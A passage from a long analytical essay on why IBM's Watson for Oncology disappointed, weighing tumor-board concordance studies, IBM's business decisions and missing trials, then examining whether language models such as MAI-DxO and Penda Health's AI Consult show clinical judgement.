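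In the stomach cancer studies, most disagreements had little to do with experience. Watson's agreement rate, whether high or low, is weak evidence about whether it had clinical judgement. Wu and colleagues found that simple decision trees, which apply a guideline step by step, often agreed with tumor boards more than Watson did. A German tree matched the board for 99% of 1,873 prostate cancer patients, counting treatments "for consideration". It had no clinical experience, but it followed the same guidelines as the doctors.

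### Why agreement does not show better care

Watson could agree with doctors on 90% of patients and be either more or less accurate than they are. Suppose a tumor board makes the right choice for 85 of 100 patients and Watson agrees with it on 90. If the board is wrong in all ten cases where they disagree, and Watson is right, then Watson is right for 95 patients. If the board is right in all ten, Watson is right for only 75. IBM's Norden told Fierce Biotech that the Manipal study was not designed to prove either the machine or the doctors right, although he also thought the 90% agreement rate validated the system as useful.

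Norden had a point if the aim was to save time. Manipal's board could discuss only one case in six, and a program that reliably gave the same answers as the board could have helped with the rest. But Watson could have improved the board's decisions only in cases where it disagreed with the board and was right.

There is a little evidence on how often Watson changed doctors' minds. In a Chinese study that Oehring and colleagues describe, ten oncologists chose treatments for 1,977 breast cancer patients before and after seeing Watson's options. They changed their decision in 5% of cases. Suwanvecho and colleagues add that the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. That increase is a benefit if the guidelines are right for those patients, but it is not evidence that anyone lived longer.

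In the Qingdao study, patients whose treatment Watson marked green or orange survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After Tian and colleagues adjusted for the stage of the cancer and two other features of the tumor, the death rate was still 63% lower in the first group. They saw this as support for Watson's safety and effectiveness.

However, the tumor board chose every treatment before doctors entered the cases into Watson. The study shows only that patients whose treatment was on Watson's list did better, and *confounding by indication* could easily explain that. Doctors tend to give standard treatments to patients with straightforward disease and try others when those are unsuitable or have failed. Six patients in the second group received apatinib, a drug whose main evidence is in stomach cancer that has spread and resisted two earlier treatments.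 Such patients would probably have died sooner than the others whatever Watson recommended.

The groups also differed from the start. About 21% of the first group had early cancer (stage I or II), compared with 8% of the second. Adjusting for stage removes some of this difference, but it doesn't account for differences within a stage, such as how many lymph nodes the cancer had reached. Among patients with the most advanced cancer, the difference in survival was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

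The drugs given to the second group are another reason for doubt. About half of those patients received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues describe as similarly safe and effective for stomach cancer. If they are right, the doctors' departure from Watson's list would not explain worse results among the patients who received that combination.

In Shanghai, too, the patients whose treatment Watson did not support died sooner. Aikemu and colleagues think this was probably largely because those patients were older and had more complicated disease. A randomized trial of Watson would have avoided this problem, but IBM had not run one.

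### Doctors with less expertise

Studies of how often Watson agreed with expert boards may miss the doctors it could help most, because experts have little to gain from its advice. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) tested this at a cancer center in New Jersey, in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. They gave descriptions of 88 women with breast cancer to three breast cancer specialists and ten "novices", who were oncologists who mainly treated other cancers. The doctors chose treatments first without Watson and then, for some cases, with it. Alongside Watson's advice, they saw which treatments similar patients elsewhere had received, from a database run by the company Cota. Employees of IBM and Cota co-wrote the paper.

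The novices chose a green or orange treatment in 256 of 339 decisions (75.5%) without Watson and in 323 (95.3%) with it. The specialists' total hardly changed, going from 70 of 78 decisions to 69. McNamara and colleagues concluded that Watson had improved the novices' treatment decisions.

But the study used Watson's own colors to score the decisions, so a novice who followed Watson's advice would score better even if the advice was bad. The result is more convincing because the specialists, working without Watson, had chosen green or orange treatments in 88% of their decisions. A novice whose choices moved closer to Watson's was therefore usually moving closer to the specialists' choices as well.

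But the novices ended up agreeing with Watson more than the specialists did, which suggests that they sometimes followed it where a specialist would not have. Seven of the 88 patients accounted for 59% of the specialists' disagreements with Watson. One was an 85-year-old for whom Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three specialists wanted chemotherapy. The specialists did not change their choices for these patients after seeing Watson's advice. A novice would have had less reason to resist it. The study did not test whether novices could tell good advice from bad.

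UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital without cancer specialists, had even more to gain. Its doctors used a version of Watson that Bumrungrad had adapted, and they followed nearly all of its suggestions. Chen called it incredibly beneficial, though he was not neutral, since his company owned most of the hospital. But this is a good argument for Watson, and the strongest one, because the preferences of New York specialists, even with an American bias, were probably better than those of generalists with almost no cancer training.

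The same hospital also had the least protection against Watson's mistakes. In Bangkok, oncologists could ignore an option that was too toxic for a 75-year-old. If the doctors in Mongolia accepted nearly everything, they would have accepted that too. Some treatments on the list may have been unavailable or unaffordable in Mongolia. Whether patients did better overall depends on how bad the earlier decisions were, and nobody seems to have published a comparison. Coiera likewise thought the Manipal study did not yet support the idea that Watson would help hospitals with less expertise.

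### Language models and tumor boards

Researchers now test language models on cancer cases in much the same way. Fifteen studies in Wu and colleagues' review compared such models, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with tumor boards. They were much smaller than most of the Watson studies, and eight of the fifteen had 20 patients or fewer.

Several studies from 2026 have the same weakness. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports that models agreed with a board on 60% to 70% of 107 decisions about cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of them. If naming the same type of treatment as the board was enough to count as agreement, a program that recommended chemotherapy every time would have scored 72%. The paper acknowledges that a board's decision is not necessarily the only correct one.

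Agreement also depends on which model researchers test and what they give it. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, experts rated how well each model's advice matched the board's. ChatGPT-5 Thinking did best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had many more poor ratings. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5, when given guidelines, agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a specialized medical model that was not given them. The comparison was uneven, but it fits the experience with Watson and the decision trees, where agreement depended heavily on having the same guidelines as the doctors. Most of these models have since been replaced, so the rates may be too low for current ones. Even so, a stronger model would still be scored against the board's decisions,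 which may be wrong.

A study can avoid relying on the board by judging both sides against a separate standard. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared ChatGPT and a board with German guidelines on 30 cases. Both followed the guidelines fully in 17. ChatGPT was more likely to depart from them where the board did, which suggests that the same cases were difficult for both. There was only one case in which ChatGPT departed from them seriously while the board followed them fully. This is reassuring about routine cases. But in difficult cases, where a specialist's experience should matter most, departing from the guidelines may be the right decision, so comparison with them cannot show who was right.

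Researchers can also test whether the advice was useful. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a test with 17 patients and two small models that ran on local computers. The board made its decision as usual, then read the models' advice and could revise the decision. The models' first-choice treatment matched the board's for only 35% and 41% of patients. But for one patient, the board changed its recommendation after one model's output noted that a follow-up examination had not yet been done. An ordinary concordance study would probably have counted that advice as a disagreement.

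## Whether business decisions explain the failure

Most of the differences between Watson's and tumor boards' recommendations for stomach cancer came from local drugs, prices and insurance rules, which a careful company could have built into its software. Many people who followed Watson therefore blame IBM's management. They argue that the company sold an unfinished product, promised far too much and never fitted it into hospitals' daily work, and that a better-run company might have succeeded.

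A lot of evidence supports this view. It explains well why IBM disappointed its customers and lost money, but less well why specialists learned so little from Watson's advice.

### Pressure to sell

By September 2017, IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, Scientific American reported. IBM employed 7,000 people in its Watson health division and expected health care to become a $200 billion market. A company in that position has a strong reason to sell early. But 21 quarters is just over five years, so the decline began in 2012 and can't explain IBM's first promises, made in February 2011, the day after the quiz show.

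IBM received several warnings, Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in July 2021, in an account summarized in Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* David Ferrucci, who led the original Watson team, had cautioned colleagues that the machine was built to identify word patterns and predict correct answers to questions, and was not a general answer machine ready for the business world. Ferrucci, who left IBM in 2012, told Lohr that this "wasn't the marketing message."

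Martin Kohn, IBM's former chief medical scientist, recalled advising the company to start with a very specific problem, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. His account may be accurate, but in 2012 he also made large promises for Watson in cancer care.

Ferrucci's warning fits both the technical and the business explanations. It was about what the technology could do, and ignoring it was a business failure by IBM's managers.

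Ari Caroline led a team of analysts at Memorial Sloan Kettering and saw the start of its partnership with IBM. In Aventine's podcast *How IBM’s Big Bet Failed*, Caroline says the hospital had proposed a research project in which the two sides would teach Watson to read doctors' notes. Instead, the team dealt only with IBM's corporate staff, who "wanted a lot of data, and they wanted time with clinicians". Watson was frequently wrong and gave recommendations when it had too little information. IBM fixed individual errors without changing the underlying system. Caroline's account is first-hand but not neutral, because relations with IBM had become so tense that Caroline's boss took Caroline off the project around the end of 2013.

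The hospital also had a financial interest in the product. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, told Fortune that the hospital shared revenue from it with IBM, in an arrangement similar to a drug license.

### What IBM claimed

IBM advertised Watson with celebrities such as Serena Williams and Bob Dylan. In 2018 its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told Fox Business that Watson would give patients in India world-class care by assisting their doctors with "the diagnosis and the treatment". Watson for Oncology did not make diagnoses, and IBM's managers had seen Andrew Norden's slides on its unsafe recommendations in 2017.

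Some customers misunderstood what they were buying. Watson's database held the preferences of Sloan Kettering's doctors. But Robert Garrett, who ran a group of New Jersey hospitals that used a version of Watson, believed the database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

IBM was also vague about what Watson was for. In 2016 Bill Evans, Watson Health's marketing chief, told MM+M that there were probably a thousand uses and "no single thing we're trying to do". By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson.

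Eliza Strickland investigated IBM's medical AI work for IEEE Spectrum in 2019. According to Dark Daily's summary of her article, IBM had announced almost 50 partnerships and projects, and most had come to nothing. Robert Wachter told Strickland that IBM had come in with "marketing first, product second", but he also called medicine "an incredibly hard set of problems". Strickland did not blame marketing alone either, judging that the two big cancer projects showed "a fundamental mismatch" between what machine learning seemed to offer and what doctors needed from a working product (quoted by the radiology blogger Doctor Dalai, 2019, in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*).

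Strickland also asked why IBM had never sold a diagnostic tool. Ajay Royyuru, an IBM vice president, said there was no business case for one, because experts already diagnose well and AI would not displace them however good it was. This commercial reasoning depends on a judgement that doctors' expertise is hard to beat. It is also debatable, because the US National Academies had reported in 2015 that improving diagnosis was an urgent matter of public health.

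### The missing trials

IBM sold Watson for Oncology without first running a clinical trial to see whether it helped patients. Regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require one. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, thought a trial was too risky for IBM once hospitals were using the product, because a result showing only a small benefit would hurt the whole company.

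Norden, by then a former IBM executive, defended the decision. Doctors accept many practices that nobody has tested in a randomized trial, and Norden pointed out that nobody had run such a trial of parachutes either. Norden thought giving doctors the best information was so obviously useful that it needed no proof. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed. Ossorio thought that because Watson influenced treatment, IBM should have had to show it was safe and effective before selling it.

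Ossorio has the better argument. People who jump without a parachute nearly always die, so nobody needs statistics to see that parachutes work. Any benefit from Watson would have been much smaller and harder to see, because its users were already treating patients.

Computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of medical software, had also looked obviously useful. It marks suspicious areas on breast scans for a radiologist to check. Doctor Dalai, citing the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner, recounts that early studies suggested it would help find 20% more cancers. In one very large later study, biopsies rose by 20%, but cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. That is one more in every 20,000, which could have been due to chance. Oakden-Rayner attributes this result to radiologists paying less attention to areas the computer had not marked. Watson's users could have become less careful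 in the same way, and only a study of real patients would have shown it.

A good trial could also have helped decide between the two explanations. If patients had done better with Watson, its poor sales would clearly have been a business problem.

### Cost and extra work

Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, and some also paid for consulting. Connecting Watson to their electronic records was expensive. According to a 2017 report by the financial firm Jefferies, potential clients of Watson in general were backing away because of the consulting costs. Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, adds that some large companies had wanted a finished product but found that Watson was a set of technologies they would have to combine themselves.

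If a hospital did not connect Watson to its records, staff had to type in each patient's details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week on this, enough for about 13 to 18 patients at Andrew Seidman's estimate of 5 to 7 minutes each. The typing was a nuisance, but it alone would hardly make a hospital give up valuable advice. Jupiter's oncologists, though, had told STAT's reporters that Watson's advice on one patient contained nothing they did not already know, and advice like that would not justify even this modest amount of work.

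### The finances of the sale

SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022) cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Watson Health had revenue of about $1 billion a year and was not profitable. IBM's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2022 record a price of $1,065 million for the health assets IBM sold and a pre-tax gain of $258 million. The gain is relative to the value left on IBM's books, which falls as a company writes off what it bought, so it does not mean that the venture made money. IBM had paid about $4 billion for its four main health acquisitions, nearly four times what it received.

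These figures are weak evidence about Watson for Oncology, which could have earned only a small part of the revenue. In the same 2018 interview, Rometty spoke of more than 100,000 patients. Even if hospitals had paid the top price of $1,000 for each of 100,000 patients, IBM would have received $100 million, a tenth of one year's revenue. Most of the money must have come from other products, such as the databases and imaging software that IBM sold off in 2022.

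The acquired companies provide better evidence of bad management. Phytel sold a system for communicating with patients, which did not have to choose cancer treatments, and it had been ranked first in its market. Telecare Aware's *Coffee break reading* reports that it went from 150 clients to 80 under IBM. Becker's Hospital Review's *Laid-off IBM Watson Health workers call AI initiative a bust* reports that two Phytel engineers complained that their company had released no new tools under IBM and had just burned through money. IBM described the layoffs as a necessary restructuring. Laid-off staff have reason to be bitter, but the loss of nearly half of Phytel's clients suggests that IBM could damage a health business even when the difficulty of clinical judgement was not the cause.

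### Partners with time and money

If bad management was the main cause, Watson should have done much better with partners who had ample money and were willing to wait. MD Anderson spent more than $60 million and still had a system that often put patients' treatments in the wrong order. At the University of North Carolina, oncologists who had seen *Jeopardy!* assumed that Watson was an answer machine, while gaps and errors in the genetic data frustrated IBM's engineers. "We talked past each other for about a year," said Norman Sharpless, who headed the cancer center there. IBM's marketing may have caused the oncologists' misunderstanding, but it did not cause the problems with the data.

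Sloan Kettering was the most patient partner. According to Caroline, Kris stepped down as head of chest oncology and saw far fewer patients to work on Watson. The doctors could teach Watson to find the main result of a clinical study, but not to read the article as they would. Kris told Strickland that the information that changes a doctor's treatment "may not be the major point of the study". An oncologist might read a trial of a new drug mainly for what it shows about patients with weak kidneys. Knowing what to look for in an article is part of clinical expertise, and willing experts had worked for years without managing to teach it to Watson.

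Caroline might reply that IBM lacked the hospital's patience, since it never took up the research project. Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, thought the company had also spent too little. He calculated that IBM put about 11.5 times its annual earnings into its mainframe computer in the 1960s, and that the same multiple for Watson would be $137 billion. More money would have paid for more engineers and cleaner data. But Greulich also thought IBM should stop trying to cure cancer, which suggests that the goal was a problem as well as the budget.

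### Genomics and trial matching

The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for IBM's narrower products. These had the same brand and sales staff, so bad management should have hurt them too. But if expertise was the obstacle, they should have worked better, because they needed much less clinical judgement.

Packt Hub's summary of Strickland's article counts Watson for Genomics among Watson's successes. According to the summary, the product took a laboratory's list of the mutations in a patient's tumor and reported the relevant drugs and clinical trials within seconds. In 2017, researchers at the University of North Carolina published a test on 1,018 patients whose tumors a panel of experts had already reviewed. Watson found potentially useful mutations that the panel had not identified in 323 of them (32%). For nearly a quarter of the 323, this was because a clinical trial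 had opened within the past month.

A machine that reads everything should beat a doctor at this. But the comparison gave Watson an advantage, because the panel had worked earlier, with older information. Finding a drug or trial that matches a mutation also does not show that the patient will benefit. Babu Guda of the University of Nebraska Medical Center, whose team tried Watson on breast cancer patients' genes, said that only testing its results in real patients could show whether they were accurate.

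IBM's trial-matching product compared patients' records with the entry rules of clinical trials. In a 2017 pilot at Highlands Oncology Group in Arkansas, a coordinator needed 110 minutes to check 90 patients against three breast cancer trials by hand, and 24 minutes with Watson. In 2018 IBM and the Mayo Clinic reported that enrollment in Mayo's breast cancer drug trials rose 80% in the 11 months after it introduced the system. But Mayo had also assigned a team of coordinators to screen patients, and they may account for much of the increase. A more systematic routine can help even without the computer, as with the abdominal pain program from Leeds.

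The narrow products therefore seem to have done their jobs fairly well, as the expertise explanation predicts, but not all of them succeeded commercially. IBM had sold Watson for Genomics through large partners, including Quest Diagnostics and Illumina, but discontinued it in 2020. According to Lohr, it was not useful or flexible enough to be a winning product. IBM had also discontinued Watson for Oncology by July 2021. Neither explanation accounts for both the narrow products' fairly good performance and their mixed commercial results.

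### Where the software fitted in

No hospital had Watson for Oncology fully connected to its records, widely used and properly tested. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, told Aventine that the project barely integrated patients' data and that IBM had not cleaned the data well.

Cleaning medical data takes practical knowledge of how hospitals work, as one of Kohane's examples shows. Among white men aged 50 to 65 with a low white blood cell count, 53% of those tested at three in the morning die within three years, compared with fewer than 3% of those tested at three in the afternoon. Blood drawn at night usually comes from a hospital patient who looks very ill, while an afternoon test is often routine. Any doctor or nurse knows this, but the laboratory result does not include it. Engineers who connect software to hospital records need some of this knowledge,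 so poor integration and missing expertise are partly the same problem.

Gachon Gil Medical Center in South Korea came closest to making Watson part of its routine. Patients sat with five doctors while Watson's advice appeared on a large screen. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, said that junior doctors could use survival figures to challenge their seniors, and that patients went home with the relevant articles. If Lee is right, doctors and patients did benefit, but mostly from seeing the published evidence. Even at Gil, Watson's first choice matched the doctors' for fewer than half of the patients with stomach or bowel cancer.

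The best example of good integration is a non-Watson system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, through the hospital's own record software. Suchi Saria, a researcher who also runs a medical AI company, developed it. In a two-year study at five hospitals, the system identified 82% of sepsis cases, and staff considered 89% of its alerts. Patients received antibiotics almost two hours sooner, and Saria's team estimated that deaths fell by about 18%. The study was not randomized, so the estimate for deaths is uncertain.

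Saria spent years working on data, false alarms and the habits of busy staff, all of which IBM had neglected. But sepsis was also an easier problem than Watson's. Saria's system has to answer one question, and doctors usually find out within days whether the patient had sepsis. Watson recommended cancer treatments, and doctors may never find out whether another drug would have worked better.

Part of the difficulty with cancer treatment would have remained whatever IBM did. David Howard, a health policy professor at Emory University, argues that cancer doctors have too little good information, not too much. Dark Daily reports him saying that only a handful of the articles published each year are high-quality randomized trials. Specialists mostly know the results of those trials already, so Watson had little to add where they existed. For patients whose treatment no such trial covered, including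 some of the bladder cancer patients in the training session, even a better-managed Watson would have had to rely on the experience of a few doctors.

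## Whether systems trained on text can acquire clinical judgement

A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to follow instructions. Like Watson, language models have never treated a patient. If clinical judgement comes only from practice, they should lack it too, however well a company manages and sells them. They are a better test of this idea than Watson, which had many other faults that could explain its failure.

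### How language models differ from Watson

Watson kept its documents and searched them for each question. A language model can answer from its *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the program reads part of a text, predicts the next word and changes its weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. Suppose the text describes a man with a fever, a new heart murmur and needle marks on his arm, and the next word is "endocarditis". To predict it, the program has to connect those findings with the disease. After many texts, the weights hold a lot of information about which findings go together, although nobody wrote it down as rules.

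Language models avoid some of Watson's weaknesses. They are not limited to answers found by a search, and because they process the whole case together, they can learn that two findings usually have one cause. But a model answering from its weights can't reliably identify the passage an answer came from, and it can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Developers often let models search for documents as well, which brings back part of Watson's approach.

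IBM gave the medical Watson mostly reference works, articles and quiz questions, whereas language models also train on case reports and teaching discussions in which doctors explain why they preferred one diagnosis to another. Developers then train the models further by rewarding good answers. A *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o3, writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. This resembles the deliberate practice that Norman recommended for doctors, with many problems and quick feedback. However, the feedback comes from an answer key or someone's rating rather than from what happens to a patient.

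### What written cases contain

One view is that text already contains much of what doctors learn from practice. A good case report includes most of an illness script: who the patient was, how the symptoms developed, what the doctors first suspected and what changed their minds. A model can train on more cases than any doctor will see in a lifetime. Some of what doctors pick up without noticing also makes their judgement worse, so a model does not need it. The residents, for example, misread a banker's heart tracing because they had just seen another banker with a heart attack.

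The opposing view is that the written record leaves out what matters most. Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, so they tend to drop details that turned out to be irrelevant and make their reasoning look more orderly than it was. Journals prefer unusual cases, and few people write about routine ones, such as another patient with a cough. Few can say exactly what made a patient look ill, so this tacit knowledge may never be written down. Most reports also include little about how the patient did years later.

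A doctor is also responsible for the patient. Someone who may have to explain a missed heart attack to the family has a strong reason to double-check and to remember the mistake. This is a good argument for leaving the final decision to a person, but a weaker one for thinking that a program can't acquire clinical judgement, since a program could learn to double-check if its training rewarded that.

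The two views lead to different predictions. If the second view is right, models should do well on published cases, which someone has already written up, but much worse when they have to decide what to ask, judge how much a new fact matters or choose a treatment when there is no agreed answer.

### Diagnosing hard cases one step at a time

WatsonPaths got the whole case and a list of possible answers. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft designed a test that provides neither. They used 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and at first gave the doctor or program only two or three sentences about each patient. One case starts with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, too little oxygen in his blood and cloudy patches on a lung scan. The doctor or program can then ask questions, order tests or commit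 to a single diagnosis.

A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If someone orders a test that is not in the published case, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies found problems in eight, none of which revealed the diagnosis. A third model marks the final diagnosis as correct if treatment would be largely the same as for the true one.

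Microsoft's system for this test is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks tests that would distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the others' work for mistakes.

The first results, from 2025, were as follows. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the programs attempted all 304.

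| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best got only 41% right. But they were not allowed to look anything up, which made the comparison unfair. Microsoft published a newer version in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO was right in about 83% of cases, while doctors who could consult references were right in about 36%, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that Microsoft tried models from several companies and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

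One case in the newer paper shows what the five roles can add. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that fell out. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's stomach bypass and low-fruit diet, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. Textbooks describe these signs and causes of scurvy, so GPT-5 probably had the facts but pursued the wrong idea for too long.

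In an earlier case, the diagnosis depended on what the patient was asked. The patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Used on its own, o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Because of when the symptoms started, MAI-DxO included something swallowed in the hospital among the possible causes. It generated a question about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

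The five roles raised o3's score by only about three percentage points, though, and IT之家 reports that much of the newer version's improvement also came from better underlying models. Most of the ability to diagnose these patients was therefore already in models that had learned largely from text.

One objection to the score is that the models might have read the cases in training and memorized them. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing the system, MAI-DxO. Most of these cases had appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones, so memorization can't explain much of the score.

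The result also shows how much software has improved since INTERNIST-1, whose knowledge base covered fewer than half of the cases its builders took from the same series. However, they also compared their program with the invited experts, who did best. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO only with generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Diagnostic skill is case-specific, so 12 years of family practice may help little with scurvy or histoplasmosis. The test therefore compares a program trained on text about nearly every disease with doctors working mostly outside their own experience, and it can't show how much relevant experience helps a doctor.

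### Ordinary emergency patients

Common illnesses are a fairer test, because doctors have seen them many times. The 2025 cases included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so nobody could tell how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that was not there. For the newer paper, Microsoft added cases from a database of American emergency department visits. MAI-DxO got 80% of these right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). IT之家 reports that it was 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on common emergency cases. If both figures come from the same comparison, the doctors got about 47% right.

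MAI-DxO was also well ahead of the doctors on these cases, though by less than on the rare ones, where it was 2.3 times as accurate. One would expect a smaller gap if experience helps with familiar diseases, but the remaining lead is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system can't diagnose well without having practiced medicine.

*In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, from The Public's Radio, describes another study in which a model diagnosed real patients' cases better than emergency doctors did. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who did not take part, called the technology "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". The researchers stressed that the study used only text, whereas doctors also use images, sounds and patients' behavior.

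This limitation affects almost all of these tests. When the gatekeeper reports a heart murmur, someone has already put a stethoscope on the patient's chest, recognized the sound and thought it worth writing down. A doctor working through a chat window also can't see that a patient is pale or frightened. The tests show that a model can reason well from findings that doctors have put into words, but not whether it could do without those doctors.

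### How much should a new fact matter?

The *script concordance test* was designed to measure judgement under uncertainty. Each question gives a short case, a diagnosis or plan that a doctor is considering, and one new fact. The test-taker rates how far the fact should change the doctor's mind, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Examiners give the same questions to a panel of experienced doctors and award credit for each answer according to how many panel members chose it.

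Suppose a woman has sudden chest pain, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, then learns that she took a 12-hour flight the day before. If six of ten panel members choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, an answer of +1 earns full credit, +2 earns half (3 ÷ 6) and 0 earns a sixth (1 ÷ 6). Any other answer earns nothing.

Language models have done worse on this test than on ordinary exams. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (2025), McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 such questions. The best, o3, scored about 68%. The models often matched or beat medical students but did not match senior residents or experienced doctors. The reasoning models chose the extreme ratings, +2 and −2, too often, so they tended to overreact to new information.

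This is some of the best evidence that models lack something doctors acquire in practice, because people's scores on the test rose with clinical experience, while the models already had an excellent knowledge of facts. But like the studies of Watson's agreement with tumor boards, the test rewards thinking like the experts on the panel. If long flights did make a clot much more likely, a model that answered +2 would be right and still lose half the credit. The models McCoy and colleagues tested are also out of date, and newer ones may do better.

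Models can also lose the uncertainty that doctors express. When doctors write "possible pneumonia" instead of "pneumonia", they record part of their judgement, which other doctors use to decide on tests and treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 such expressions, sorted into five levels of certainty. They tested whether three language models kept the original wording when processing the documents. The models often did so less than half the time, and they had difficulty distinguishing adjacent levels. A doctor who relies on a model's summary may therefore mistake a suspected diagnosis for a confirmed one.

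Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models on medical questions and reached a pessimistic conclusion. In one of their examples, a 22-year-old man's lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face, and this has happened before. Repeated swelling after minor injuries suggests a hereditary condition that doctors treat with plasma. An older open model, Llama 3.3, recommended epinephrine, the usual treatment for a severe allergic reaction. Its answer mentioned that plasma can help in the hereditary form, but it failed to recognize that the patient had it. Much like the student in the endocarditis case, the model did not pick out the important details.

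Even the best models in the study struggled to answer more than half of the questions correctly. But most of the questions came from a collection limited to those that fewer than half of an earlier group of AI systems had answered correctly. Choosing questions this way tends to produce low scores for similar models, and several did worse than random guessing. The study also found that every model was weak at *induction*, drawing a general rule from observations. All 50 induction questions came from one set, about the findings of research papers, so the models may have had trouble with that set rather than with induction in general. The models, which included o3 and GPT-4o, date from 2024 and 2025.

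The results for models are less favorable on treatment than on diagnosis. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options and adapting care to the person. Training may be part of the reason. A laboratory can often confirm a diagnosis, so developers can reward a model for getting it right. They have no such reliable answer for patients like those in Watson's bladder cancer session, where specialists had little evidence for any option. Developers can reward a model for agreeing with specialists, but it will then learn their mistakes too, as Watson did.

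### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on far more patients than any other project described here. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks their notes in the background as they type. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice. A red alert warns of a possible danger, and the clinical officer has to read it before continuing. The tool used GPT-4o, a general model, which Penda gave local guidelines and examples of each color.

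NPR described one case in *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. His heart rate was high, and the tool displayed a reminder in a yellow box to check his heart. She listened and heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. Any textbook could supply the same reminder, but the tool displayed it when it was useful, and a trained person was still needed to hear the murmur.

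*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without AI Consult. Some of the researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult, or one diagnostic error avoided in about every 18 visits. But reviewers who see only the notes may rate a fuller note more highly even if the patient got the same care. When Penda later called the patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

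A randomized trial followed. IBM had sold Watson for Oncology without running one first. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' health as well as clinicians' performance.

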